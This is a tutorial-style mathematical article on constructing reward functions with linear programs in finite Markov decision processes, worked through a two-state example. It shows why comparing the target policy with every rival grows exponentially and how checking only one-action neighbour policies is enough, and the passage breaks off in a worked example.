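# Reducing exponentially many policy comparisons in linear programs that construct reward functions

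## Rewards, policies and the linear program that connects them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, so whoever writes the reward function, the rule that produces these numbers, decides which behaviour is best. Most work in the field starts from a reward function and looks for the best behaviour. In the reverse problem, a designer knows how the agent should act and needs a reward function under which acting that way beats every alternative.

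If the environment is finite and the designer knows it completely, the designer can find such a reward function by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves routinely. The difficulty is that the program must account for every alternative policy, and the number of these policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal and used a linear program to choose among them, aiming to recover the reward behind observed behaviour. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, used similar programs to design reward functions, and proved that for some tasks no reward function of the standard kind exists.

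### Environments, policies and values

An environment here is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a table of transition probabilities, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a start state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number R(s,a) to each pair of a state s and an action a. Some formulations let the reward depend on the next state as well, but in a single environment one can average over the next state to get a reward of the form R(s,a), as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) does.

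A policy assigns one action to each state. A randomised policy assigns probabilities over actions instead, but "policy" alone means the deterministic kind. A policy's score is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t and the first step counted as step 0. This discount keeps the infinite sum finite and gives earlier rewards more weight.

A small environment illustrates most of what follows. It has two states, x and y, and the agent starts in x. From either state, action a always leads to x and action b always leads to y. The discount factor is 1/2. A policy's name is its action in x followed by its action in y, so ba takes b in x and a in y. The four policies are aa, ab, ba and bb.

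Their scores from the start state, the start values, follow from tracing where the agent goes.

- Under aa the agent stays in x and collects R(x,a) at every step. The weights 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 2, so the start value is 2R(x,a).
- Under ab the agent also stays in x. It never reaches y, so its instructions for y make no difference, and the start value is again 2R(x,a).
- Under ba the agent alternates between x and y. It collects R(x,b) at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, with weights 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and R(y,a) at the steps in between, with half that weight. The start value is (4/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,a).
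- Under bb the agent collects R(x,b) once, moves to y and stays there. The remaining weights 1/2 + 1/4 + … add up to 1, which gives R(x,b) + R(y,b).

The state value V^π(s) is the expected discounted reward of policy π when the agent begins in s, and the start value is V^π at the start state. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action a once in s and then follows π. It equals R(s,a) plus γ times the expected state value of the next state. The difference Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) is the advantage of a, which Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, describes as the gain from using a once before returning to the policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for (x,b) and (y,a) and 0 for the other two pairs. Policy ba then earns 1 at every step, so with γ = 1/2 its value is 2 in both states. Taking a once in x earns 0 and leaves the agent in x, so the action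 value is 0 + (1/2)(2) = 1 and the advantage of a in x is 1 − 2 = −1.

### Occupancy vectors

Each start value above is a fixed set of weights multiplied by the rewards. The weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on R. For a policy π, the weight on the pair (s,a) is the expected discounted number of times the agent is in s and takes a:

> ρ^π(s,a) = Σ_t γ^t · Pr(state s and action a at step t).

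The list of these weights is the policy's occupancy vector. In the example:

| Policy | States visited | (x,a) | (x,b) | (y,a) | (y,b) | Start value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | x, x, x, … | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2R(x,a) |
| ab | x, x, x, … | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2R(x,a) |
| ba | x, y, x, y, … | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 | (4/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,a) |
| bb | x, y, y, … | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | R(x,b) + R(y,b) |

The general identity takes one line. The start value is a sum over time steps of γ^t times the expected reward at that step, and the expected reward at step t is a sum over pairs of R(s,a) times the probability of that pair. Swapping the two sums collects all the probabilities belonging to one pair, and they add up to ρ^π(s,a). So

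> start value of π = Σ_(s,a) ρ^π(s,a) · R(s,a) = ρ^π · R,

the dot product of the occupancy vector with the reward, if one writes the reward as a vector too.

These vectors can be found by solving linear equations instead of summing infinite series. Let n(s) be the total weight on state s. The agent is in s either because it started there or because it moved there on the previous step, which adds one factor of γ. So n(s) equals 1 if s is the start state and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the expected inflow from all states. For ba this gives n(x) = 1 + n(y)/2 and n(y) = n(x)/2, with solution n(x) = 4/3 and n(y) = 2/3. An environment with a thousand states needs a thousand such equations per policy, and the solution is unique because γ is below 1. The entries of an occupancy vector add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 2 here. Some papers, including *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*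 (2026), normalise the vector so that its entries add up to 1, which rescales every start value by the same factor.

The start value is linear in the reward and in the occupancy vector, but not in the policy. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives this nonlinearity as the reason for changing variables. Suppose the reward is 1 on (x,a) and 0 elsewhere, and the agent always chooses b in y. The agent earns 2 if it always chooses a in x and 0 if it never does. If it tosses a fair coin each time it is in x, it earns 2/3 rather than the average of 1, because the first b takes it out of x for good. The occupancy vector accounts for this effect, since its entry for (x,a) is 2/3.

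A dot product is linear in each vector when the other is fixed, so linear programming can be used in two ways here. The older use fixes the reward and solves for the occupancy vector. As *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes, the possible occupancy vectors form a convex polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies, and finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over that polytope. Reward construction instead fixes the policies, computes their occupancy vectors once, and solves for the reward.

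### The basic program

Say that the designer wants policy ba to beat policy bb by at least some amount ε. In terms of start values this is

> (4/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,a) ≥ R(x,b) + R(y,b) + ε,

or, after moving everything to one side, (1/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,a) − R(y,b) ≥ ε. The fractions are known numbers. The unknowns, the rewards and ε, appear only multiplied by constants and added together. Any statement of the form "policy 1 beats policy 2 by ε" becomes one such inequality, (ρ¹ − ρ²) · R ≥ ε, however complicated the environment.

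A linear program consists of unknown numbers, a list of linear inequalities or equations that they must satisfy, and a linear quantity to make as large or as small as possible. A solver returns the best values, or reports that no values satisfy the list, or reports that the quantity can grow without limit. Call the policy that should win the target policy, and all other policies its rivals. The basic program is then:

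> Choose R and ε to maximise ε, subject to
>
> ρ^target · R ≥ ρ^π · R + ε for every rival policy π,
>
> −1 ≤ R(s,a) ≤ 1 for every pair (s,a).

The number ε is the margin by which the target must beat every rival. Linear programs do not accept strict inequalities, so the usual replacement for "greater than" is "at least ε more", with ε made as large as possible. If the largest ε is positive, the solver has found a reward function under which the target beats every rival. If it is 0, no allowed reward function does this. The largest ε is never negative, because setting every reward and ε to 0 always satisfies the constraints.

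For the target ba, the rivals aa and ab contribute the same inequality twice and bb contributes another:

> (4/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,a) − 2R(x,a) ≥ ε
>
> (1/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,a) − R(y,b) ≥ ε

With rewards between −1 and 1, the left side of the second inequality is at most 1/3 + 2/3 + 1 = 2, which it reaches when R(x,b) = R(y,a) = 1 and R(y,b) = −1. The first inequality then becomes 2 − 2R(x,a) ≥ ε, which ε = 2 satisfies as long as R(x,a) is 0 or less. So the best margin is 2, and any R(x,a) from −1 to 0 attains it. Which of these rewards we get depends on the solver.

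The list of rivals can leave out randomised policies because the occupancy vector of a randomised policy is a weighted average of the occupancy vectors of deterministic ones. Its start value is the same weighted average of theirs, so a target that beats every deterministic rival has at least as high a start value as any randomised policy. The margin ε is guaranteed only against deterministic rivals, however, since a randomised policy can be arbitrarily close to the target and so have almost the same start value.

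### Why the rewards need bounds

The all-zero reward gives every policy a start value of 0, so every policy is optimal under it, including the target. A program that only required the target to be at least as good as its rivals could therefore return this reward as a valid solution. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* that any constant reward has the same defect, because a reward of c at every step gives every policy a value of c/(1−γ).

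Less obvious rewards also make all policies tie. Batra constructs them by picking any number v(s) for each state and setting R(s,a) to v(s) minus γ times the expected v of the next state. Every action in state s then has value exactly v(s), so the choice of action doesn't matter. In the example, v(x) = 1 and v(y) = 0 give R(x,a) = 1/2, R(x,b) = 1, R(y,a) = −1/2 and R(y,b) = 0. This reward differs between actions, yet all four policies have a start value of 1. Requiring a positive ε rules out all such rewards.

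Maximising ε requires limits on the reward. If a reward R gives a positive margin ε, then 10R gives a margin of 10ε, because both sides of every inequality scale together. Without limits on R, the best ε is therefore 0 when the target cannot win and unbounded when it can. Zhu and colleagues cap the size of the rewards for this reason. Abel and colleagues' pseudocode maximises ε under the policy comparisons alone, with no bounds on the reward. Read literally, it has no finite optimum whenever a suitable reward exists, so anyone implementing it has to add the bounds.

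The choice of −1 and 1 is a convention. Bounds of −5 and 5 would multiply the best margin by five without changing which targets can win. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a single reward number has no meaning by itself. The meaning is in the ordering of policies, which stays the same when all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant. Another convention fixes ε at 1, drops the bounds and tests only whether any reward satisfies the list. It answers that question equally well but doesn't find the widest margin for a given size of reward.

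### When the answer is obvious, and when it is not

A simple way to make a single policy optimal is to give a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the action that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The target policy then receives 1 at every step, so its start value is 1/(1−γ), the highest possible under this reward. Any policy that takes a different action in a state it reaches has a strictly lower value. Policies that differ from the target only in states the agent never reaches, like aa and ab above, have the same value, and no reward can separate them because their occupancy vectors are identical. The construction needs no solver and no transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call the problem "rather trivial" when the task is one deterministic policy and the reward may depend freely on state and action.

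A linear program becomes useful when the designer cannot, or does not want to, reward actions directly.

The most common restriction is a reward that depends on the state alone. In the example, the unknowns shrink to R(x) and R(y), and the start values become 2R(x) for aa and ab, (4/3)R(x) + (2/3)R(y) for ba, and R(x) + R(y) for bb. With ba as the target again, its lead over aa is (2/3)(R(y) − R(x)), which is positive only if R(y) is larger than R(x), and its lead over bb is (1/3)(R(x) − R(y)), which is positive only if R(x) is larger than R(y). These conditions contradict each other, so the best margin is 0. With bb as the target, setting R(x) = −1 and R(y) = 1 puts it 2 ahead of aa and 2/3 ahead of ba, for a margin of 2/3. Because the reward cannot depend on the action, distinguishing these two cases required comparing policies.

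*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) samples about 10 million random reward functions for a small textbook grid world with a goal, a lava square and slippery movement. Each function gives every state a reward between −1 and 1. About 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, made the target policy optimal. The paper's linear program finds such reward functions directly. It also covers rewards built from features, where the designer sets only a few numbers (in this grid, a penalty per step, a reward for reaching the goal and a penalty for the lava) that determine every state's reward. Feature rewards fit the basic program because each R(s) is a linear expression in these numbers.

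Other designers start with a reward that already exists and want to disturb it as little as possible. Suppose the existing reward in the example is 1 for (x,a) and 0 for the rest, so that aa wins with a start value of 2, and the designer now wants ba to win by a margin of 1. Replacing the reward with 1 for each of ba's actions and 0 otherwise works, and changes three entries by 1 each, a total of 3. There is a cheaper way. Lower R(x,a) from 1 to −1/2 and R(y,b) from 0 to −1: then aa and bb both earn −1, ba earns 0, and the total change is 2.5. Nothing cheaper exists. Writing c₁ to c₄ for the changes to R(x,a), R(x,b), R(y,a) and R(y,b), the two comparisons require

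> (4/3)c₂ + (2/3)c₃ − 2c₁ ≥ 3 and (1/3)c₂ + (2/3)c₃ − c₄ ≥ 1,

and half of the first plus all of the second gives −c₁ + c₂ + c₃ − c₄ ≥ 2.5. The sizes of the four changes must therefore add up to at least 2.5. Here the objective is the total change, ε is a fixed number, and the bounds on R become unnecessary because the cost of change already stops the rewards from running away. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) treats a version of this problem and gives an explicit formula for environments in which the policy has no influence on which states the agent visits. The formula cuts the rewards of competing actions wherever they exceed a threshold for that state, and raises the reward of the desired action.

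A third reason is the margin itself. In the example, a reward of 1 for ba's actions and 0 for the rest gives start values of 2 for ba, 1 for bb and 0 for aa. That is a margin of 1, while the program achieves a margin of 2. An agent that computes the best policy exactly needs only a positive margin, but a wider one may help a learning agent, which works from noisy estimates and can misjudge a near-tie. Sowerby and colleagues measured a similar quantity, the gap between the values of the best and second-best actions in a state. On a chain of 60 states, a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere produced a gap of about 0.0024, a penalty of 1 per step produced 0.0485, and the reward from their program produced 0.0509. An agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates action values by trial and error, learned faster under the last two rewards than under the first. This suggests that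 a wider margin helps learning, but the evidence comes from small grids and chains, and the margin in start value is a different quantity from the gap in a single state.

Finally, one reward may have to serve several policies or several environments. The simple construction does not work in general for a task that accepts more than one policy, because rewarding every acceptable action also rewards unwanted mixtures of them. Several environments cause no problem if the target is one policy and the reward can depend on the action, since rewarding the target's actions works whatever the transitions are. If the reward depends only on the state, the environments can conflict. Consider a copy of the example in which a leads to y and b leads to x. In the original, bb beats the other policies only if R(y) exceeds R(x). In the copy, bb keeps the agent in x, and it beats the policies that leave x only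 if R(x) exceeds R(y). No single reward therefore works in both environments, although each has a suitable reward of its own. Abel and colleagues use a similar pair of environments, also with rewards on states alone, to prove that this can happen. To decide such cases, they compute occupancy vectors separately in each environment and put all the resulting inequalities into one program with a single unknown R.

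## Why comparing a policy with every other policy grows exponentially

In the two-state example, the basic program had only three comparisons, and two of them were identical. Larger environments have far more policies to compare, and soon there are too many for a computer to list.

### Counting the rivals

A policy can choose any available action in each state, regardless of its choices in other states. With |A| actions available in each of |S| states, there are |A|^|S| policies. One of them is the target, so the program has |A|^|S| − 1 comparisons. If some states offer fewer actions than others, the number of policies is the product of the numbers of actions available in each state.

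Every additional state multiplies the number of policies by |A|, the number of actions. Abel and colleagues ran most of their tests in environments with 4 states and 3 actions, which have 3⁴ = 81 policies. They also used a textbook grid, four cells wide and three high with one cell walled off, which has 11 states, 4 actions and 4¹¹ = 4,194,304 policies. An environment with 100 states and 4 actions has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ policies.

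These counts assume that a policy applies the same rule at every step. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-values Markov decision processes* (Mifrani and Noll, 2025) studies problems that end after a fixed number of steps, where the rule may change between steps. The count is then raised to the power of the number of decisions. With 4 states, 3 actions and ten decisions, there are 81¹⁰ policies, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹.

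In some tasks, several policies are acceptable, and each only has to beat every policy outside the acceptable set G. Comparing every policy in G directly with every policy outside it takes |G| × (|A|^|S| − |G|) inequalities. With 81 policies, two of them acceptable, that is 2 × 79 = 158. The number is largest when about half the policies are acceptable, at 40 × 41 = 1,640. If the acceptable policies must also tie with one another, the same task can be written with one equation for each acceptable policy after the first and one inequality for each policy outside G. The total is then |A|^|S| − 1 again, or 80 in this case, which removes the factor |G| but still grows exponentially with the number of states.

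### What one comparison costs

Writing down a comparison requires the other policy's occupancy vector, which is found by solving |S| linear equations in |S| unknowns. Solving a system of this size takes on the order of |S|³ arithmetic steps (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013, *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*). For a single policy this is little computation, about a million steps for 100 states. The table uses |S|³ as a rough step count and assumes a billion steps per second and 8 bytes for each entry of each occupancy vector.

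| States | Actions | Policies | Time to compute all vectors | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 5 microseconds | 8 kilobytes |
| 11 | 4 | 4,194,304 | 6 seconds | 1.5 gigabytes |
| 20 | 4 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 100 days | 700 terabytes |
| 100 | 4 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 5 × 10⁴⁹ years | 5 × 10⁶³ bytes |

The direct method works for the textbook grid but becomes impractical for problems only slightly larger. Faster arithmetic barely raises that limit. Littman and colleagues mention a theoretical method that lowers the exponent from 3 to 2.376, which for 100 states would make the computation for each policy about 18 times faster, ignoring constants. With four actions, adding just three states multiplies the number of policies by 64, which more than cancels that gain.

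Abel and colleagues estimate that solving a linear program with N policy comparisons takes time of order N³. Adding one state with four actions makes the list of comparisons four times as long, which by that estimate multiplies the bound on solving time by 64.

### Rivals with identical occupancy vectors

Much of the list is unnecessary. In the simplest case, the policies aa and ab from the example never visit y, so they contribute the same inequality.

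*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* gives the general rule that two policies have the same occupancy vector exactly when they behave identically in every state with positive weight in that vector. A deterministic policy that visits k states therefore shares its vector with all |A|^(|S|−k) deterministic policies that choose the same actions in those k states, counting itself. If a policy visits 10 of 100 states and there are 4 actions, about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ policies have the same vector, and one inequality covers them all. In the textbook grid, two of the 11 cells end the episode. The agent never acts in those two cells, so the 16 ways of assigning actions to them don't change the vector, and at most 4⁹ = 262,144 distinct vectors remain.

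(A policy that duplicates the target is a separate difficulty, since its inequality reads 0 ≥ ε.)

Removing duplicates does not solve the problem in general, because a little randomness in the environment can eliminate them. Suppose that in the two-state example each action fails a quarter of the time: a leads to x with probability 3/4 and to y with probability 1/4, and b does the reverse. Every policy now visits both states, and the occupancy vectors are all different:

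| Policy | (x,a) | (x,b) | (y,a) | (y,b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 7/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| ab | 5/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| ba | 0 | 7/5 | 3/5 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 5/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

Mifrani and Noll prove the corresponding result for their fixed-length problems. When every policy can reach every state at every step, each deterministic policy has its own vector, so there are exponentially many vectors. Otherwise, there are generally fewer vectors than policies.

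### Randomised rivals

Randomised rivals add nothing to the list, since their occupancy vectors are weighted averages of deterministic ones. In the original example, without failures, the policy that tosses a fair coin in x and always chooses b in y has the vector (2/3, 2/3, 0, 2/3). This is one third of the vector of ab plus two thirds of the vector of bb:

> (1/3) × (2, 0, 0, 0) + (2/3) × (0, 1, 0, 1) = (2/3, 2/3, 0, 2/3).

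The weights are unequal even though the coin is fair, because policy ab spends a discounted total of 2 steps in x and bb spends only 1. The average has to give bb twice the weight of ab to use a and b equally often in x.

The same construction works in any finite environment:

1. Pick a visited state where the policy randomises. For each action it might take there, make a copy of the policy that always takes that action in that state and is otherwise unchanged.
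2. Choose weights for the copies so that their average occupancy vector uses the actions in that state in the original proportions. In all other states the copies already agree with the original.
3. The equations that define occupancy vectors are linear, so the average satisfies them too. Since it also has the original policy's action proportions in every visited state, it must be the original policy's vector.
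4. Each copy randomises in one state fewer. Repeat until every copy is deterministic.

*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) splits a policy at a single state in the same way for problems where a policy's score is its long-run average cost per step, so the result does not depend on discounting.

Multiplying each deterministic comparison by its weight and adding the results gives the comparison with the coin-tossing policy. If the target beats both ab and bb by ε, it beats the coin-tossing policy by (1/3)ε + (2/3)ε = ε. If the average gives the target itself a weight of w, the guaranteed lead shrinks to (1 − w)ε.

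Comparing the target with rivals that remember the past or change their rule over time is also unnecessary. In *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025) study processes that eventually stop producing rewards, and allow policies that depend on the whole history. Under a uniform condition on how quickly the process stops, they prove that any policy evaluated under d reward functions has the same d values as some mixture of at most d + 1 deterministic policies. The result covers discounted problems if one treats 1 − γ as the probability of stopping after each step. With a single reward function, d is 1, so any rival has the same start value as a mixture of at most two deterministic policies. A target that does at least as well as each of them therefore does at least as well as the rival.

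Averaging cannot shorten the list of deterministic policies in the same way. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* proves that every deterministic policy's occupancy vector is a corner of the polytope of occupancy vectors. A corner is never an average of other points in the polytope.

### Comparisons that follow from others

Some deterministic comparisons are still redundant, because each of them also involves the target. Change the example so that the agent moves from x to y and from y to x whatever it does. Its actions now affect only its rewards. With γ = 1/2, the total weight is 4/3 on x and 2/3 on y under every policy, so the start value of bb, for instance, is (4/3)R(x,b) + (2/3)R(y,b). Let bb be the target. It beats ab and ba by ε if

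> (4/3)(R(x,b) − R(x,a)) ≥ ε
>
> (2/3)(R(y,b) − R(y,a)) ≥ ε.

Adding the two gives

> (4/3)(R(x,b) − R(x,a)) + (2/3)(R(y,b) − R(y,a)) ≥ 2ε.

The left side is bb's lead over aa. The first two comparisons already guarantee a lead of 2ε, and the third requires only ε, so the program can drop the third without changing which rewards it allows.

Abel and colleagues use the same kind of dependence to show that no reward function can express certain tasks. In their example, the designer accepts only the two policies that use different actions in the two states, here ab and ba. In the environment above, the start values of ab and ba always have the same sum as those of aa and bb. If ab and ba tie for the best value, aa and bb must have that value too, so no reward function can make only ab and ba optimal.

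When actions do affect where the agent goes, the comparisons must be weighted before they are added. In the version where actions fail a quarter of the time and aa is the target, the comparison with bb equals 9/4 times the comparison with ab plus 25/28 times the comparison with ba. For the entry (x,a), for example, (9/4)(7/4 − 5/3) + (25/28)(7/4 − 0) = 7/4, and the other three entries match too. So if aa beats ab and ba by at least ε each, it beats bb by at least (9/4 + 25/28)ε = (22/7)ε. The comparison with bb is therefore unnecessary, even though all four vectors are different.

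Dropping a comparison of this kind never weakens the margin. If the weights added up to 1 or less, the dropped rival's vector would be a weighted average of the target's vector and the remaining rivals' vectors. A corner cannot be such an average unless it duplicates one of those vectors. The weights therefore add up to more than 1, and the implied lead is at least ε.

By Farkas's lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities, the requirement that the target policy do at least as well as a given rival follows from other such requirements only if it is a sum of them with nonnegative weights. A solver can search for these weights with another linear program, but to search the full list of comparisons, it must first write the list down.

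A problem with exponentially many policies can still be solved efficiently. The best policy for a known reward is also one of |A|^|S| candidates, and a common way to find it is policy iteration, which repeatedly changes actions where a change improves the current policy. Since each round improves the policy, no policy comes up twice, so the number of policies is a trivial upper limit on the number of rounds, as Mansour and Singh (2013) note in *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration*. The actual number can be much smaller. Littman and colleagues show that policy iteration takes polynomial time when it makes improvements in all states at once and the discount factor is fixed.

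A long list of constraints can sometimes be replaced with a shorter one. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximises a risk measure, the average over the worst share of rewards, with a linear program that has a constraint for every deterministic policy. With 11 states and 4 actions, that program has 4,194,394 constraints, while an equivalent program obtained through duality has 100. For reward construction, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, call the full list intractable and prove that, in environments where every policy keeps returning to every state, it is enough to compare the target with its |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbour policies. With 11 states and 4 actions, there are 33 neighbours. Which short list implies all the other comparisons in the discounted program, and can a designer write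 it down without first making the long one?

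## Testing only the policies that change one action

The short list consists of the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state, and a designer can write it down directly. These neighbours are enough in a Markov decision process, as long as the search looks at the advantage of each action in every state, because an identity splits the gap between any two policies into one-action pieces. In many other optimisation problems, two changes can each do harm alone but help in combination, so a search that tries one change at a time misses the improvement.

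### The performance difference identity

Take two deterministic policies, π and π′. Write n′(s) for the expected discounted number of visits that π′ makes to state s from the start state. The advantage A^π(s,a) is, as before, the gain from taking a once in s and following π afterwards. Then

> start value of π′ − start value of π = Σ_s n′(s) · A^π(s, π′(s)).

The visits are those made under π′, and the advantages are relative to π. States where both policies choose the same action contribute nothing, because π's action has an advantage of 0.

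To prove the identity, let the agent follow π′, and call the state and reward at step t s_t and r_t. By the definition of the action value, the expected advantage of the agent's action at step t is the expected value of r_t + γV^π(s_(t+1)) − V^π(s_t). Multiply this by γ^t and add up the steps:

> [r₀ + γV^π(s₁) − V^π(s₀)] + γ[r₁ + γV^π(s₂) − V^π(s₁)] + γ²[r₂ + γV^π(s₃) − V^π(s₂)] + …

The term γV^π(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γV^π(s₁) in the second, and the same happens between every pair of adjacent brackets. If we stop after step m, the sum is the discounted rewards so far, minus V^π(s₀), plus γ^(m+1)V^π(s_(m+1)). The last term shrinks to 0 as m grows, because the values are bounded and γ is below 1. The expected total is therefore the start value of π′ minus the start value of π. Grouping the sum by state instead of by step gives the right-hand side of the identity.

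*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) contains this telescoping proof. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) uses the equations that define occupancy vectors to prove a version for a fixed number of steps. It credits the result to Howard (1960) and to Kakade and Langford (2002).

We can check the identity numerically with the earlier reward of 1 for (x,b) and (y,a) and 0 for the other two pairs, under which ba has value 2 in both states. The advantage of a in x is −1, and so is the advantage of b in y. Policy bb differs from ba only in y, which it visits a discounted total of once. The identity therefore gives a difference of 1 × (−1) = −1, which matches the start values of 1 for bb and 2 for ba. Policy aa differs from ba only in x, which it visits a discounted total of twice, so the identity gives a difference of 2 ×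 (−1) = −2, which matches aa's start value of 0.

The gap can also be computed from ba's visits and bb's advantages. Again, only y contributes. Policy ba visits y with weight 2/3. Under bb the state values are 1 in x and 0 in y, so the advantage of a in y is 1 + (1/2)(1) − 0 = 3/2. The product (2/3)(3/2) = 1 is the same gap as before, although both factors have changed. The proof of the margin result below depends on choosing the right version.

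### Why one-action tests are enough

Suppose that in every state π′ takes an action whose advantage relative to π is 0 or more. Then every term in the identity is 0 or more, so π′ has at least as high a start value as π. The proof holds for any start state, so π′ is at least as good as π from every state. This is the policy improvement theorem. The improvement is strict if π′ visits a state where its action has a positive advantage.

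Policy iteration relies on this theorem. Its correctness is very well established. *Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes proofs in both Coq and Isabelle/HOL, two programs that verify every step of an argument.

Reward construction uses the theorem with the signs reversed. If no action has a positive advantage relative to π in any state, then every term in the identity is 0 or less for any π′, so no policy has a higher start value than π. This holds even if π′ differs from π in many states. Those changes interact, since a different action in one state alters how often the agent visits the others, but this affects only the weights n′(s), which cannot be negative. The advantages stay fixed because each one assumes that the agent returns to π after a single step.

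So a reward makes the target optimal if

> A^target(s,a) ≤ 0 for every state s and every action a other than the target's.

These conditions are linear in the reward. With the target fixed, its state values solve linear equations in which the rewards are the constant terms, so each state value, like each start value, is a weighted sum of rewards with fixed weights. Action values and advantages are too. There are |S| × (|A| − 1) inequalities, which is 8 for 4 states and 3 actions, compared with 80 in the full list. For 100 states and 4 actions, there are 300.

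The conditions are also necessary if the target visits every state. Were some action to have a positive advantage in a visited state, the neighbour that takes it there would beat the target. (In states that the target never visits the conditions can be stricter than they need to be, a complication that gets its own section.)

*Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024) calls the identity striking because it is exact for any two policies, and uses advantages to bound a policy's distance from the optimum from above and below. The upper bound matters here because solvers work to a finite tolerance and may return a reward that slightly violates some conditions. If no advantage exceeds δ, the identity limits any rival's lead to δ times its total visits, which is δ/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, a violation of one millionth in every state could put a rival ahead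 by up to one ten-thousandth in start value. This is harmless if the target's margin is much larger, but it is a good reason not to accept a margin about the size of the solver's tolerance.

### Keeping the margin

The basic program asks for more than optimality. It asks for a lead of ε in start value over every rival, and an advantage is not a difference in start value. The identity converts one into the other. Take the neighbour that uses action a in state s and agrees with the target everywhere else, and write m(s,a) for the discounted number of visits that this neighbour makes to s. Only one term of the identity survives:

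> target's lead over the neighbour = m(s,a) × (−A^target(s,a)).

If the target visits s, the neighbour does too, because the two policies behave identically until the agent first reaches s. So m(s,a) is positive, and the lead is positive exactly when the advantage is negative.

Substituting this into the identity for an arbitrary rival π′ shows that the target's lead over π′ is a weighted sum of its leads over neighbours, one for each state s where π′ departs from the target. The weight is n′(s)/m(s,π′(s)), the rival's visits to s divided by the neighbour's, so finding it doesn't require searching the exponential list. This explains the weights 9/4 and 25/28 found earlier for the comparison of aa with bb when actions fail a quarter of the time. For y, the visits are 3/4 under bb and 1/3 under ab, so the weight is (3/4)/(1/3) = 9/4. For x, they are 5/4 under bb and 7/5 under ba, so the weight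 is (5/4)/(7/5) = 25/28.

The formula alone does not guarantee the margin. A rival may visit a state less often than the neighbour does, as bb does with x, and the corresponding weight is then below 1. If all of a rival's weights were small, a lead of ε over each neighbour would imply a lead of only a fraction of ε over the rival.

Rakhsha and colleagues prove that this never happens in environments where every policy visits every state. By their lemma, a policy in such an environment beats all others by at least ε if and only if it beats each of its neighbours by at least ε. The original paper measures policies by long-run average reward. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) extend the lemma to discounted rewards in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. They multiply every start value by 1 − γ, so a margin of 1 on their scale is a margin of 1/(1−γ)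 here.

One direction is immediate because every neighbour is a rival. For the other direction, suppose the target beats each neighbour by at least ε > 0, and let π be a rival that differs from the target in k ≥ 2 states.

1. The target is optimal. Its lead over each neighbour is positive, so every other action has a negative advantage relative to the target, and the previous argument applies.
2. Write the identity with the target's visits and the rival's advantages. The target's lead over π is the sum, over the k states where they differ, of the target's visits to s times A^π(s, target's action). This sum cannot be negative, because the target is optimal.
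3. The target visits all k states. If every one of these advantages were negative, the sum would be negative too. So in at least one of the k states, switching π to the target's action has an advantage of 0 or more.
4. Make that switch. By the policy improvement theorem the start value does not fall, and the new policy differs from the target in only k − 1 states.
5. Repeat until one difference is left. The last policy is a neighbour of the target, and its start value is at least that of π. The target beats this neighbour by ε, so it beats π by at least ε.

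Any rival can therefore be turned into the target by switching one action at a time without ever lowering the start value. The last policy before the target is a neighbour, so no rival has a higher start value than the best neighbour.

The proof uses less than the lemma assumes. Steps 1 and 3 need the target to visit every state, but it makes no difference which states the rivals visit. This matters in practice, because in environments without randomness it is common for some policy to get stuck in a corner, and the stronger assumption then fails. (If the target itself misses a state, its neighbours there tie with it exactly, and no positive ε is possible.)

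The earlier argument about corners of the polytope gives a shorter proof, because it shows that the weights n′(s)/m(s,π′(s)) add up to at least 1 whenever the target visits every state.

### The short program at work

In the two-state example without failures, let bb be the target, so that the agent should move to y and stay there. It visits both states, so the reduction applies, although aa and ab never reach y. The neighbours of bb are ab, which changes the action in x, and ba, which changes the action in y. With rewards between −1 and 1, the program is to maximise ε subject to

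> R(x,b) + R(y,b) − 2R(x,a) ≥ ε
>
> R(y,b) − (1/3)R(x,b) − (2/3)R(y,a) ≥ ε.

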